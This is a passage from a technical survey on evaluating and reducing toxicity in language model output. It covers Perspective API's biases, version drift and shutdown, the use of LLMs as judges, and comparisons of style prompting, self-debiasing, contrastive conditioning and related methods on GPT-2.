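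The effect behind this objection is large. Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated on the balanced dataset, so that 70% of the texts scored 0.7 are toxic, which is odds of 7 to 3. In a collection where only one text in ten is toxic, the odds before scoring are 1 to 9. A score of 0.7 multiplies them by 7/3, which gives odds of 7 to 27, or a probability of about 21%. The ranking of the texts stays the same, so comparisons between methods suffer less than absolute claims, but a score above 0.5 no longer means that a text is more likely toxic than not.

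Perspective is also less accurate on machine-written text. Three of the RealToxicityPrompts researchers judged 100 web documents and agreed with Perspective on 88% of them. On 100 texts by GPT-2, agreement was 80%, and the correlation between their judgements and the scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. Jigsaw had trained Perspective on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, which are a different kind of text from GPT-2's 20-token fragments.

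### Perplexity and Dist-n

A model could avoid toxicity by writing gibberish, so researchers usually report a measure of fluency as well. Perplexity is the most common. A reference model reads the output $y$, which has $n$ tokens, and computes how probable each token was given the ones before it:

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln P_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

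If the reference model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Text with lower perplexity is more predictable and usually more fluent.

Dist-n measures variety by dividing the number of distinct word sequences of length $n$ by the total number of sequences of that length. "Very very very good" has two distinct words out of four, so its Dist-1 is 0.5. It has two distinct adjacent pairs out of three, so its Dist-2 is 0.67.

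Toxicity and fluency scores don't measure whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning, so tests of rewriting score that separately. For example, "What a lovely evening" scores well on both as a rewrite of the complaint about the gate. If the model gave this answer to every opening, Dist-n would show the repetition only if the researchers pooled all outputs before counting distinct n-grams.

Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good writing, since clichés and endlessly repeated phrases are highly predictable. A random list of different words makes no sense but has a perfect score on Dist-1, which measures variety. Using both measures partly makes up for the weaknesses of each, but a fluent response that evades the prompt can still score well on both.

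Some studies use perplexity differently and measure how well a detoxified model still predicts human text. Here, too, the number can miss a serious fault. Welbl and colleagues prove a bound for filters that reject some of a model's outputs. Let $p(x)$ be the original probability of a text and suppose that the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. The filtered model then gives the text a probability of at least $\varepsilon\, p(x)$, so its loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) rises by at most

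$$\frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

A badly biased filter might accept only one in a hundred texts about actresses. The model would then almost never write about actresses, but for a document of 100 tokens, the loss would rise by at most 0.046 and perplexity by less than 5%.

A model's loss can also be worse even when people rate its text almost as highly. When Welbl and colleagues trained a model only on the least toxic 22% of their documents, its loss was as high as that of a model about a third of its size. Yet human raters found its continuations almost as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent as the unfiltered model's, with differences of at most four percentage points.

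### High scores that people do not share

Welbl and colleagues also tested how well Perspective scores match human judgement after detoxification. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter base model and three methods, alone and in combination: removing toxic documents from the training data, filtering the output, and PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal state during generation. With all three methods together, the toxicity probability for non-toxic openings, as scored by Perspective, fell from 0.44 to 0.01.

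They then showed openings and continuations to a pool of 49 raters, with 300 samples for each setting and at least three raters per sample. The raters judged whether the continuation added to the toxicity of the opening. Texts with high scores had become rare, so the researchers included more of them and corrected for this in the averages.

Average human ratings and automatic scores for each method fell together, so the methods did reduce toxicity as people perceive it. But among individual texts that still scored above 0.75, raters considered far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the detoxification became stronger. After the strongest measures, most of the texts that Perspective rated as likely toxic were false alarms. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the texts scoring above 0.5 from the model with the most heavily filtered training data.

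One would expect this from any imperfect classifier. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, and a classifier catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It flags 90 toxic texts and 9 harmless ones. If a method then cuts the number of toxic texts to 10, the same classifier flags 9 toxic texts and about 10 harmless ones. A further fall in the score could then come mostly from avoiding words such as "gay", which can cause harmless texts to be flagged.

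When comparing style prompts, this makes a large difference on an untreated base model more trustworthy than a small difference between two methods that both score close to zero. The raters were also an imperfect standard, since their agreement was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

### Dialect

Dialect is one source of false alarms. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues studied two collections of tweets (about 25,000 and 100,000) that crowd workers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. A program estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. This likelihood correlated with the label "offensive" in one collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the other (0.35).

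Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. In the first collection, the classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. In the second collection, the rates of false "abusive" labels were 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively.

Part of the bias seems to come from what the raters know about the author. Sap and colleagues had crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets again, some with a note on the tweet's dialect or the author's likely race. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating for whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone fell from 0.55 without a note to 0.44 with either note. About three quarters of the workers were white, so the effect might differ in another group.

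Perspective showed similar signs. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, a score of 95%. Its scores correlated with the dialect at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections but only at 0.06 in a random sample of tweets, so the effect on ordinary text is much smaller than such examples suggest. Sap and colleagues ran these tests in December 2018. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) used data from YouTube, Twitter and recorded interviews, and still found bias in most of the tools it tested.

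Unlike a word filter, a method that rewrites text can get lower toxicity scores because of this bias. Changing "I saw his ass yesterday" to "I saw him yesterday" lowers the score by 89 points, though the original contains no insult. The drift towards formal language in Reif and colleagues' paraphrases could likewise lower toxicity scores without reducing hostility. How detoxification affects speakers of minority dialects is a separate question that belongs with the tests in difficult conditions.

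### Scores that changed over time

Jigsaw retrained Perspective API from time to time, often without telling its users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. Gehman and colleagues had originally scored it before September 2020. The number of toxic sentence openings fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% fall, although the two totals imply 46%. Of the 25,000 full sentences that had originally scored above 0.75, only about 5,000 still did.

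Rescoring also changed published rankings. At the time, the public benchmark HELM ranked 37 language models by toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that count as toxic. Its organisers had scored each model when they added it and left the result unchanged. After rescoring, 13 models had different toxic fractions and 24 had different ranks, even though the benchmark had been running for only about six months. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, moved from 35th place to 23rd with the same continuations.

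Comparisons of detoxification methods had the same weakness. One method, UDDIA, was originally compared with baselines whose scores came from an earlier study. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's outputs, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. The baselines' scores also fell, but by different amounts, and UDDIA looked more toxic relative to them than it had in the original paper.

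The openings need to be rescored along with the outputs. If they are still divided into toxic and non-toxic by their 2020 scores, the "toxic" group contains many openings that the newer version considers harmless, and the model looks better on that group than it should. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend scoring everything at the same time and publishing the date. A study that scores all its methods together avoids the worst of the problem, but its figures still can't be compared with those of a study from another year. The challenging subset inherently has a form of this problem because its 1,225 openings depend on the 2020 scores.

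### The end of Perspective API

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason for the closure.

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 critiqued it. They conclude that the service was never fit for the central role it had acquired. For example, its published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but raters were told that either was enough, so the model learned a broader notion than the one researchers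 quoted.

The survey also describes circular evaluation, in which researchers used Perspective scores to produce training labels for detoxification methods such as DExperts, then used Perspective to grade the results. A method that has learned Perspective's errors does well in such a test. Style prompting has no such training step, so a comparison on Perspective scores may be slightly unfair to it, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

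To preserve part of the old scale, Hartmann and colleagues released scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which they collected between May and August 2026. The release includes RealToxicityPrompts, so researchers will still be able to look up how the last version of the service rated those openings and their human-written endings. But the release can't be used to score new text, so from January 2027 nobody will be able to score new GPT-2 rewrites on the scale that Feng and colleagues used.

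The survey proposes ten requirements for a successor, five technical and five about governance. The technical ones include a fixed version that researchers can cite, a clear statement of what the tool measures, and a score that reflects how much people agree. The governance ones include openness, independence from any company, and funding from several institutions. Hartmann and colleagues want three academic associations to set up a permanent working group for this, and they ask Jigsaw to release its models and its instructions for raters.

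No existing classifier meets both of the first two technical requirements. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets Jigsaw published, so its definition of toxicity is much like Jigsaw's. According to its documentation, it treats swearing as toxic whatever the tone. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are downloadable models that check text against a written policy, so each user defines toxicity in a prompt.

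### Language models as judges

Many researchers now use general language models to rate toxicity. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration on X, did so because it needed to measure how severe the toxicity was, and Perspective measures how likely a text is to be toxic. GPT-4.1-nano matched human ratings better than Gemma3-4B, a small open model, but the study used Gemma because GPT-4.1-nano cost almost ten times as much.

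*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) is the most systematic comparison so far of automated toxicity scores with human ratings. Fifteen people rated each of 521 machine-written sentences for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 7, and ten language models rated the same sentences with different prompts and scales. On average over the sentences, the models' ratings differed from the human mean by 0.16 points, while Perspective's were 0.82 points below the human mean and Detoxify's were 1.03 points below it.

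That comparison is less fair to the classifiers than it looks, because the researchers converted each classifier's probability, from 0 to 1, into a rating from 1 to 7, as if it measured severity. A mildly rude sentence that only a fifth of readers would call toxic might deserve a 3 for severity, but the conversion would turn an accurate probability of 0.2 into a rating of 2.2. The language models had an advantage because they answered the same question as the people.

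The models' ratings also depended on details of the set-up. Changing only the rating scale shifted the average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of this shift came from a scale running from −3 to 3, probably because zero suggests "neutral" rather than the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. No model was best in all twelve combinations of prompt and scale. GLM-5.3 came first in four and ninth in two others. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35%.

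A model can agree closely with human raters on average and still make a systematic error. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared seven language models with crowd ratings of news comments, with 1.25 million comments in the largest test. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". All seven models had this tendency, although Haiku did not show it in conversations between people and chatbots.

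The error could distort a test of style prompting much as dialect does. If a prompt tends to turn "you never shut the gate" into "the gate is often open", a model acting as judge may record an improvement even when the original was not toxic. Yue and Vance also found that the judge that agrees better with the crowd overall can give the worse answer to a research question. When they set both models to flag as many comments as the crowd did, Haiku's ratings agreed with the crowd's better than Gemma's did. But Haiku's ratings showed toxicity rising deeper in a discussion, while Gemma's and the crowd's showed it falling.

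Language models that judge hate speech also seem to flag too much. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model's labels matched 86.4% of an earlier study's human labels and 87.6% of 900 new ones. In the new set, it labeled 58 texts as hateful that people had not, and missed 19 that they had. An error rate of about one in eight would matter little if it affected all methods equally, but a method that leaves more borderline text would receive more false alarms.

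People can correct such errors by labeling only a sample. Yue and Vance draw the sample with known probabilities and use the differences between human and model labels to adjust the overall estimate. A thousand human labels were enough to show that the rise measured with Haiku was wrong. Researchers comparing style prompting with augmented style prompting could similarly have people rate a random sample of the rewrites from each prompt, then adjust each prompt's average by the judge's error on that sample.

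## Automatic tests on base models

Feng and colleagues tested both style prompts on GPT-2 with the 1,225 openings of the challenging subset, limiting outputs to 20 tokens. They scored the outputs on six attributes with Perspective API and measured perplexity with GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Lower is better in every column of the table below. Feng and colleagues introduced TDD. Con-GI, Con-GN and random blanking follow the same procedure but choose tokens differently.

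| Method | Toxicity | Change | Severe toxicity | Sexually explicit | Threat | Profanity | Identity attack | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT-2 | 0.49 | | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 23.06 |
| Style prompting | 0.47 | −4% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 23.23 |
| Augmented style prompting | 0.41 | −16% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 23.84 |
| Word filter | 0.36 | −27% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 24.39 |
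| Random blanking | 0.31 | −37% | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 23.34 |
| FFNControl | 0.26 | −47% | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 27.24 |
| Con-GI | 0.26 | −47% | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 23.30 |
| Con-GN | 0.24 | −51% | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 23.35 |
| TDD | 0.20 | −59% | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 23.10 |

### Small effects from both prompts

The plain style prompt lowered toxicity by about 4% and the augmented prompt by about 16%. The scores have only two decimal places, so the true figure for the plain prompt could be from 2% to 6%.

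Both prompts did best on threats, where the score fell from 0.09 to 0.05. The word filter left threats at 0.09, probably because a threat such as "I know where you live" contains no word a blocklist would include. The prompts differed most on sexual content, which the augmented prompt reduced by 28% and the plain prompt by 4%. Neither prompt reduced identity attacks much.

Perplexity rose by less than 4% with either prompt, so the outputs were about as predictable to GPT2-XL as ordinary GPT-2 text. Untreated GPT-2, both prompts, the word filter and FFNControl all had the same variety scores, with Dist-1 at 0.83, Dist-2 at 0.78 and Dist-3 at 0.71.

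A difference of 0.02 could also be noise. Suppose that 0.49 is the share of toxic outputs and that GPT-2 wrote one text per opening. The standard error of a difference between two methods is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{1225} + \frac{0.47 \times 0.53}{1225}} \approx 0.02$$

The plain prompt's effect is one standard error, which chance produces quite often. The augmented prompt's effect is four standard errors, and its lead over the plain prompt is three standard errors. This calculation treats the outputs as independent, but all methods used the same openings, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller. The table is decent evidence that the augmented prompt had an effect and weak evidence that the plain prompt did.

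The prompts changed sentiment about as little as they changed toxicity. Feng and colleagues took 5,000 neutral openings from web text and requested a positive or a negative rewrite. Untreated GPT-2 produced positive text 52% of the time, compared with 55% for the plain prompt, 56% for the augmented prompt and 78% for TDD. For negative text, the figures were 48%, 51%, 53% and 87%. With 5,000 openings, a difference of three points is probably real, but it is far smaller than the effect the same kind of prompt had on LaMDA. The tests differed in their text as well as their model, since the GPT-2 test used neutral fragments and the LaMDA test used complete reviews. Still, GPT-2 responded weakly to the prompts for both sentiment and toxicity, which suggests that much of the problem is getting it to follow rewriting instructions at all.

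### How the competing methods work

GPT-2 assembles some words from fragments, so the word filter blocks any token that would complete a listed word.

FFNControl changes the model's internal calculations. It comes from Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. GPT-2 processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer contains a feed-forward network, which adds an update to the model's representation of the current token. That update is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

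$$\text{update} = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

The weights $m_i$ depend on the text so far, but the vectors $v_i$ are the same for every input. Geva and colleagues calculated which words each vector makes more likely, and found that many vectors promote a recognisable group, such as pronouns or words for drinks. In less than five minutes, they found by hand ten vectors that promote words like "safe" and "thank". They then fixed the weights of these vectors at 3, a high value.

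In Geva and colleagues' own test on the same 1,225 openings, the share of toxic outputs fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, a 47% reduction that matches the one in Feng and colleagues' table. The choice of vectors mattered greatly. Ten vectors that Geva and colleagues selected by running the promoted words through Perspective API lowered the share only to 52.7%. FFNControl also raised perplexity more than any other method in Feng and colleagues' table.

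TDD, short for Token Distribution Dynamics, edits the opening before GPT-2 continues it. For each token of the opening, it estimates how much that token pushes the model towards the words on a blocklist. Let $r_i$ be the probability that the next word is on the list minus the probability that it is not, after the model has read the first $i$ tokens. The forward score of token $i$ is

$$c_i = r_i - r_{i-1}$$

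In an invented example, listed words have a combined probability of 0.02 after "My neighbour is an" and 0.10 after "My neighbour is an idiot". Then $r$ rises from −0.96 to −0.80, and "idiot" gets a score of 0.16. A second calculation starts from the last token and adds the earlier ones one at a time. The version in the toxicity test adds each token's two scores and replaces the highest-scoring 15% of tokens with a blank space, which is about two tokens in an opening of 10 to 15.

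Con-GI and Con-GN are older methods that find influential tokens using gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in a token's representation would shift the model's preference for one next word over another. Feng and colleagues blanked the tokens these methods identified, so the differences among 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20 reflect only how well each method selects tokens.

TDD and the word filter both start with a list of toxic words, while the style prompts use only the phrase "less toxic" and rely on what the model has learned about toxicity.

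### Blanking tokens at random

Feng and colleagues report a control in an appendix that is important for style prompting. They gave the tokens random scores and blanked the top 15% as before. This deleted about two words at random and reduced toxicity by 37%, to 0.31. The reduction was more than twice that from the augmented prompt and also larger than that from the word filter.

Another control swapped the two groups of words, so that TDD looked for tokens that push the model towards harmless words. Blanking those tokens lowered toxicity to 0.33, though it should have raised toxicity if only the toxic triggers mattered.

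Random blanking does hit some triggers. Feng and colleagues estimate that a typical opening contains two or three. If an opening has 12 tokens, two of which are triggers, blanking two at random removes at least one trigger 32% of the time:

$$1 - \frac{10}{12} \times \frac{9}{11} \approx 0.32$$

With three triggers, the figure is 45%. That could explain much of the reduction, but only if removing one trigger usually made the output harmless.

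The way the openings were chosen offers another explanation. Every opening in the subset had already led GPT-2 and four other models to produce very toxic text. This selection favours wordings that happen to have that effect, such as the half-finished stock phrases among the harmless-looking openings. Almost any change to the wording therefore brings the average toxicity back towards normal. Random blanking would probably reduce toxicity less on ordinary openings.

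Under either explanation, much of the toxicity in this test depends on the exact wording of the opening. The style prompts place the whole opening between braces unchanged, including the triggers, so GPT-2 processes all of it before starting the rewrite. The request for a "less toxic" version then has to counteract the words most likely to produce toxic text.

Feng and colleagues conclude from the controls that TDD works mainly because it identifies the right tokens. This fairly explains why TDD beats its closest rivals, but it overstates the role of token identification in the whole reduction, since random blanking achieved a reduction of 0.18, about 62% of TDD's 0.29.

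Random blanking is impractical for real use because it damages the user's text, and the model may then write about something else. But it is a useful baseline, since it shows how much toxicity falls on these openings when a method uses no information about toxicity. Neither style prompt reduced toxicity as much as random blanking did.

### Gaps in the comparison

Only the style prompts asked GPT-2 for a rewrite, so the scores of 0.49 and 0.47 describe different kinds of text. The plain prompt may have greatly changed what GPT-2 wrote, even though the scores are close. If GPT-2 mostly copied the openings, the score of 0.47 would largely reflect how toxic the openings already were. Toxicity scores for the openings would have helped to settle this, but Feng and colleagues do not report them.

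Perplexity gives only weak evidence against wholesale copying from the prompt. Repeated text is very predictable to a model that has just processed the original, so copying should have lowered perplexity sharply, but perplexity did not fall at all. However, Feng and colleagues do not say whether GPT2-XL was given the prompt along with the output. Without the prompt, copied text would be no more predictable than any other text.

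They also do not say how they handled invalid rewrites. GPT-2 may close the brace after five words and then begin a new topic, or it may never close the brace. In the first case, a researcher has to decide whether the text after the brace counts. Reif and colleagues gave such failures a score of zero, but a toxicity scale has no equally natural penalty, because a useless rewrite, such as an advertisement for a writing course, can still be non-toxic. If GPT-2 often failed by producing harmless text, even the small effect of 4% would overstate how well the prompt works.

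It is unclear what the number 0.49 measures. The paper calls such values a toxic score and in one place writes them as percentages. Feng and colleagues took their set-up from Geva and colleagues and from *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* by Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021). Both of those papers report the share of outputs that Perspective scores above 0.5, but the pattern across attributes in Feng and colleagues' results does not quite fit that measure. In the two earlier papers, severe toxicity was about 84% as common as toxicity in untreated output, while in Feng and colleagues' table it is only 37% as high. The gap could arise if the table reports average scores, or if a later version of Perspective gives lower scores for severe toxicity.

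If 0.49 is a share, the plain prompt made the output acceptable for about 25 of the 1,225 openings and the augmented prompt for about 98. If it is an average, the prompts may have made many outputs slightly milder without bringing any of them below the threshold. The paper also does not report the number of outputs per opening.

The size of the model is also uncertain, because the paper identifies the model in the toxicity test only as "GPT2". It was most likely GPT2-large, which has 774 million parameters, since the paper's other experiments used that model and the paper describes GPT2-XL as larger than the model tested. A smaller version is possible. In either case, the result comes from one small model and one wording, and Reif and colleagues' sentiment test showed how much the wording can matter.

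Three human annotators rated 300 openings and their outputs from 1 to 5, once for control of the attribute and once for text quality. For control of toxicity, TDD scored 3.76, FFNControl 3.69 and the word filter 3.18. This order matches that of the automatic scores, although TDD's lead over FFNControl almost disappears. The annotators did not rate style prompting, augmented style prompting or untreated GPT-2, so nobody checked whether readers would notice the augmented prompt's 16% reduction, or whether the rewrites were relevant to the openings.

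### Self-debiasing

A description of toxicity can reduce a base model's toxic output much more when it is used to identify words to suppress than when it is used as a request. Schick and colleagues introduced this method, called self-debiasing, in the same year as the original style prompts. They first encourage the model to be toxic, observe which words become more likely, and then suppress those words in the normal output.

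For each new token, the method takes four steps:

1. The model reads the opening $x$ and computes the usual probability $p(w \mid x)$ for every possible next token $w$.
2. The model reads the opening again with an invitation in front of it, such as "The following text contains rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language:". This gives a second set of probabilities, $p(w \mid \text{inv}(x))$.
3. For every token, the method subtracts the second probability from the first. A negative result means that the invitation made the token likelier.
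4. The method scales down the tokens with negative results, leaves the others alone, rescales everything to add up to one, and draws the next token.

In symbols, with $\Delta(w)$ for the difference in the third step,

$$\Delta(w) = p(w \mid x) - p(w \mid \text{inv}(x))$$

$$\tilde{p}(w \mid x) \propto \alpha(\Delta(w)) \cdot p(w \mid x), \qquad \alpha(\Delta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta \ge 0 \\ e^{\lambda \Delta} & \text{if } \Delta < 0 \end{cases}$$

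The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength. Schick and colleagues never let the factor $\alpha$ fall below 0.01, so that no word becomes quite impossible.

Suppose that "My neighbour is an" has only two possible next words, and that the probabilities are as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | "idiot" | "engineer" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probability | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Probability after the invitation | 0.35 | 0.65 |
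| Difference $\Delta$ | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| New probability, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| New probability, $\lambda = 50$ | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| New probability, $\lambda = 100$ | 0.004 | 0.996 |

At $\lambda = 10$, the factor for "idiot" is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61. This reduces its weight from 0.30 to 0.18, and dividing by the new total of 0.88 gives 0.21. The invitation raised the probability of "idiot" by only five percentage points, but a large $\lambda$ can use this small shift to nearly eliminate the word.

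Because the formula uses a difference rather than a ratio, it mostly affects words that have a substantial probability. If the invitation raises the probability of a rare slur from 0.001 to 0.01, the slur becomes ten times as likely, but $\Delta$ is only −0.009. At $\lambda = 10$, the method would reduce the slur's weight by 9%.

Schick and colleagues tested GPT2-XL on the same 1,225 openings, with 20 tokens per continuation. They ran six invitations at once, one for each Perspective attribute, and penalised each word according to the invitation that raised its probability most. The perplexity in this table measures how well the model still predicts Wikipedia articles, so it is not comparable with the perplexity that Feng and colleagues report.

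| Method | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT2-XL | 61.1% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, $\lambda = 10$ | 45.7% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, $\lambda = 50$ | 34.7% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, $\lambda = 100$ | 29.5% | 21.4 |
| Word filter | 44.5% | |
| Further training on 10,000 non-toxic documents | 51.5% | 18.8 |
| Word filter and self-debiasing, $\lambda = 10$ | 36.5% | |

At its strongest setting, self-debiasing halved the share of toxic outputs. The rise in perplexity suggests some damage to the model, but when crowd workers judged continuations of 100 of the openings, they rated the treated ones as fluent slightly more often than the ordinary ones, 87.0% against 83.3%. They judged 19.7% of the treated continuations to be toxic, against 39.0% of the ordinary ones. Perspective had classified 31% and 69% of the same texts as toxic, so it overstated the level of toxicity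 but got the proportional reduction roughly right.

None of these papers tested self-debiasing and the style prompts under the same conditions, but all three tests on the challenging subset included a word filter, which allows an indirect comparison. The filter reduced toxicity by 27% in the tests by Feng and colleagues and by Schick and colleagues, and by 20% in the test by Geva and colleagues. Self-debiasing with $\lambda = 50$ clearly beat the filter in the two tests that included both, with reductions of 43% and 36%. The augmented style prompt did worse than the filter, with a reduction of 16%. The comparison is rough because the models, word lists and versions of Perspective differed, but the gap between self-debiasing and the augmented style prompt is wide.

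When one opening ended partway through a death threat quoted in a police report, GPT2-XL completed the threat in the same words with and without self-debiasing at $\lambda = 10$. Schick and colleagues also found that the method often suppresses harmless words. It has to judge each word before the rest of the sentence exists, so it can mistake a harmless word for a harmful one.

### Contrast by example and contrast inside the model

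Self-debiasing relies on a description of toxic text. Contrastive conditioning, which Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022), in *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, introduced, uses specimens instead. One context, $x^-$, is a collection of racist, sexist and vulgar sentences. The other, $x^+$, consists of kind ones, such as "Everyone loves kittens." For every new token, the model runs three times: once on the opening alone, once with the kind sentences in front and once with the toxic ones. With $x_h$ for the text so far, the new probability is

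$$p_{\text{new}}(w) \propto p(w \mid x_h) \left( \frac{p(w \mid x^+, x_h)}{p(w \mid x^+, x_h) + p(w \mid x^-, x_h)} \right)^{\omega}$$

The fraction is close to one when a word fits the kind context much better than the toxic one, and close to zero in the opposite case. The exponent $\omega$ sets the strength of the fraction's effect.

In the two-word example, suppose "idiot" has a probability of 0.1 after the kind sentences and 0.4 after the toxic ones, so its fraction is 0.2. "Engineer" has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, so its fraction is 0.6. With $\omega = 2$, the probability of "idiot" falls from 0.30 to about 0.05. Because the formula compares proportions, it also suppresses rare slurs that self-debiasing would mostly let through.

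Wingate and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, generating 25 continuations for each of 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Toxicity fell as $\omega$ rose, and perplexity tended to increase. The strongest setting matched PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal state during generation.

The toxic context is about 900 tokens long, which leaves little room in a model that can read only 1,024. Wingate and colleagues therefore trained a short sequence of artificial tokens to have the same effect on the model as the full context. Training took one to four hours per context on a graphics processor. The compressed versions worked at least as well as the originals, and a single artificial token often worked best. Wingate and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suspect that extreme compression preserves the context's general toxicity and discards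 its details.

The effect was stronger on the smaller models, the opposite of what Reif and colleagues saw when they ran the augmented prompt on GPT-3. This is possibly because a model using specimens only has to continue in the manner of the preceding text, which every base model learns to do, while a model using a style prompt has to connect the phrase "less toxic" with a specific change to a given sentence.

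Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, apply the contrast to the model's internal representations. The model reads the opening once after a prefix that announces abusive, harmful and racist text, and once after a prefix that announces kind and polite text. In each attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, the method records the resulting vectors, $v^-$ and $v^+$. Their difference indicates the direction in which the hostile prefix pushes the model. The model then reads the opening without any prefix, and the method pushes its vector $v$ the other way:

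$$v_{\text{new}} = v - s\,(v^- - v^+)$$

The scale $s$ is larger for heads that the hostile prefix affects more. A final adjustment restores the vectors' original overall length, so the later parts of the model receive values of the usual size.

For example, given an opening in which a speaker says "Put your hand in my face and I'm going to", GPT2-large assigned fourteen violent verbs a combined probability of more than 20% as the next word. After the reversal, this probability was close to zero, and the continuations included "talk to you" and "hug you".

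On a larger sample, Leong and colleagues drew 25 continuations per opening and counted the openings with at least one toxic continuation. Toxification reversal lowered the share from 38.2% to 17.5% for non-toxic openings and from 84.2% to 62.5% for toxic ones. Self-debiasing at $\lambda = 100$ lowered it to 20.3% and 65.5%, but its perplexity on the non-toxic openings was 21.09, compared with 13.14 for toxification reversal and 11.29 for the untreated model. DExperts had lower shares than both, at 10.0% and 42.2%. Leong and colleagues scored toxicity with a classifier they had trained to imitate Perspective, and they suspect that it favours DExperts, whose helper models may have learned similar patterns. Their human raters called most pairs a tie, but in the rest they more often judged toxification reversal less toxic than DExperts.

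In the same paper, Leong and colleagues let GPT2-large continue the non-toxic openings as usual, then passed the continuations through a model trained specifically to remove toxicity from text. The share of openings with a toxic continuation fell only from 38.2% to 34.1%, and perplexity nearly tripled, from 11.29 to 32.87. They attribute the rise in perplexity to rewrites that no longer fit the opening. Because even a specialised rewriter did poorly on a test designed for continuations, the low ranking of the style prompts in Feng and colleagues' table may partly reflect the choice of test.

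### Why contrast can succeed where a request does little

Contrast can amplify a weak response. Suppose a polite request lowers the probability of "idiot" from 0.30 to 0.25, just as the invitation raised it from 0.30 to 0.35. The prompt alone leaves the probability at 0.25. Self-debiasing starts with a shift of the same size and reduces the probability to 0.03 at $\lambda = 50$. The model only has to react to the description in the right direction, because the formula amplifies the reaction. A user of a style prompt has no such control, though repeating the request or stating it more firmly may help.

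A plain request for non-toxic text also implies that the text might be toxic. Schick and colleagues point out that somebody who announces "The following text is not racist" has probably written something that a reader could take for racist. A base model that has learned this pattern may therefore move towards the very subject that the prompt rules out. This fits the result in *Whispering Experts*, where an instruction to avoid racist, sexist and toxic content did slightly worse than no instruction. "Less toxic" contains no negation, but it implies that the original was toxic and allows the rewrite to remain so. Self-debiasing benefits from the same tendency, since its prompt is meant to elicit the unwanted words.

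Small models may have learned little about what "toxic" means. Schick and colleagues asked language models whether a text had a given attribute and compared the answers with Perspective's labels. The smallest GPT-2 was no better than chance on any of six attributes, while GPT2-XL reached an average accuracy of 72.7% and the 11-billion-parameter T5 reached 87.3%. When the question used only the term "toxic language", without a definition, the smaller models stayed at chance, though some improved when the term was "offensive, abusive or hateful language". A style prompt that asks for a "less rude and insulting" version might therefore suit GPT-2 better than one that asks for a "less toxic" version, but Feng and colleagues did not try this.

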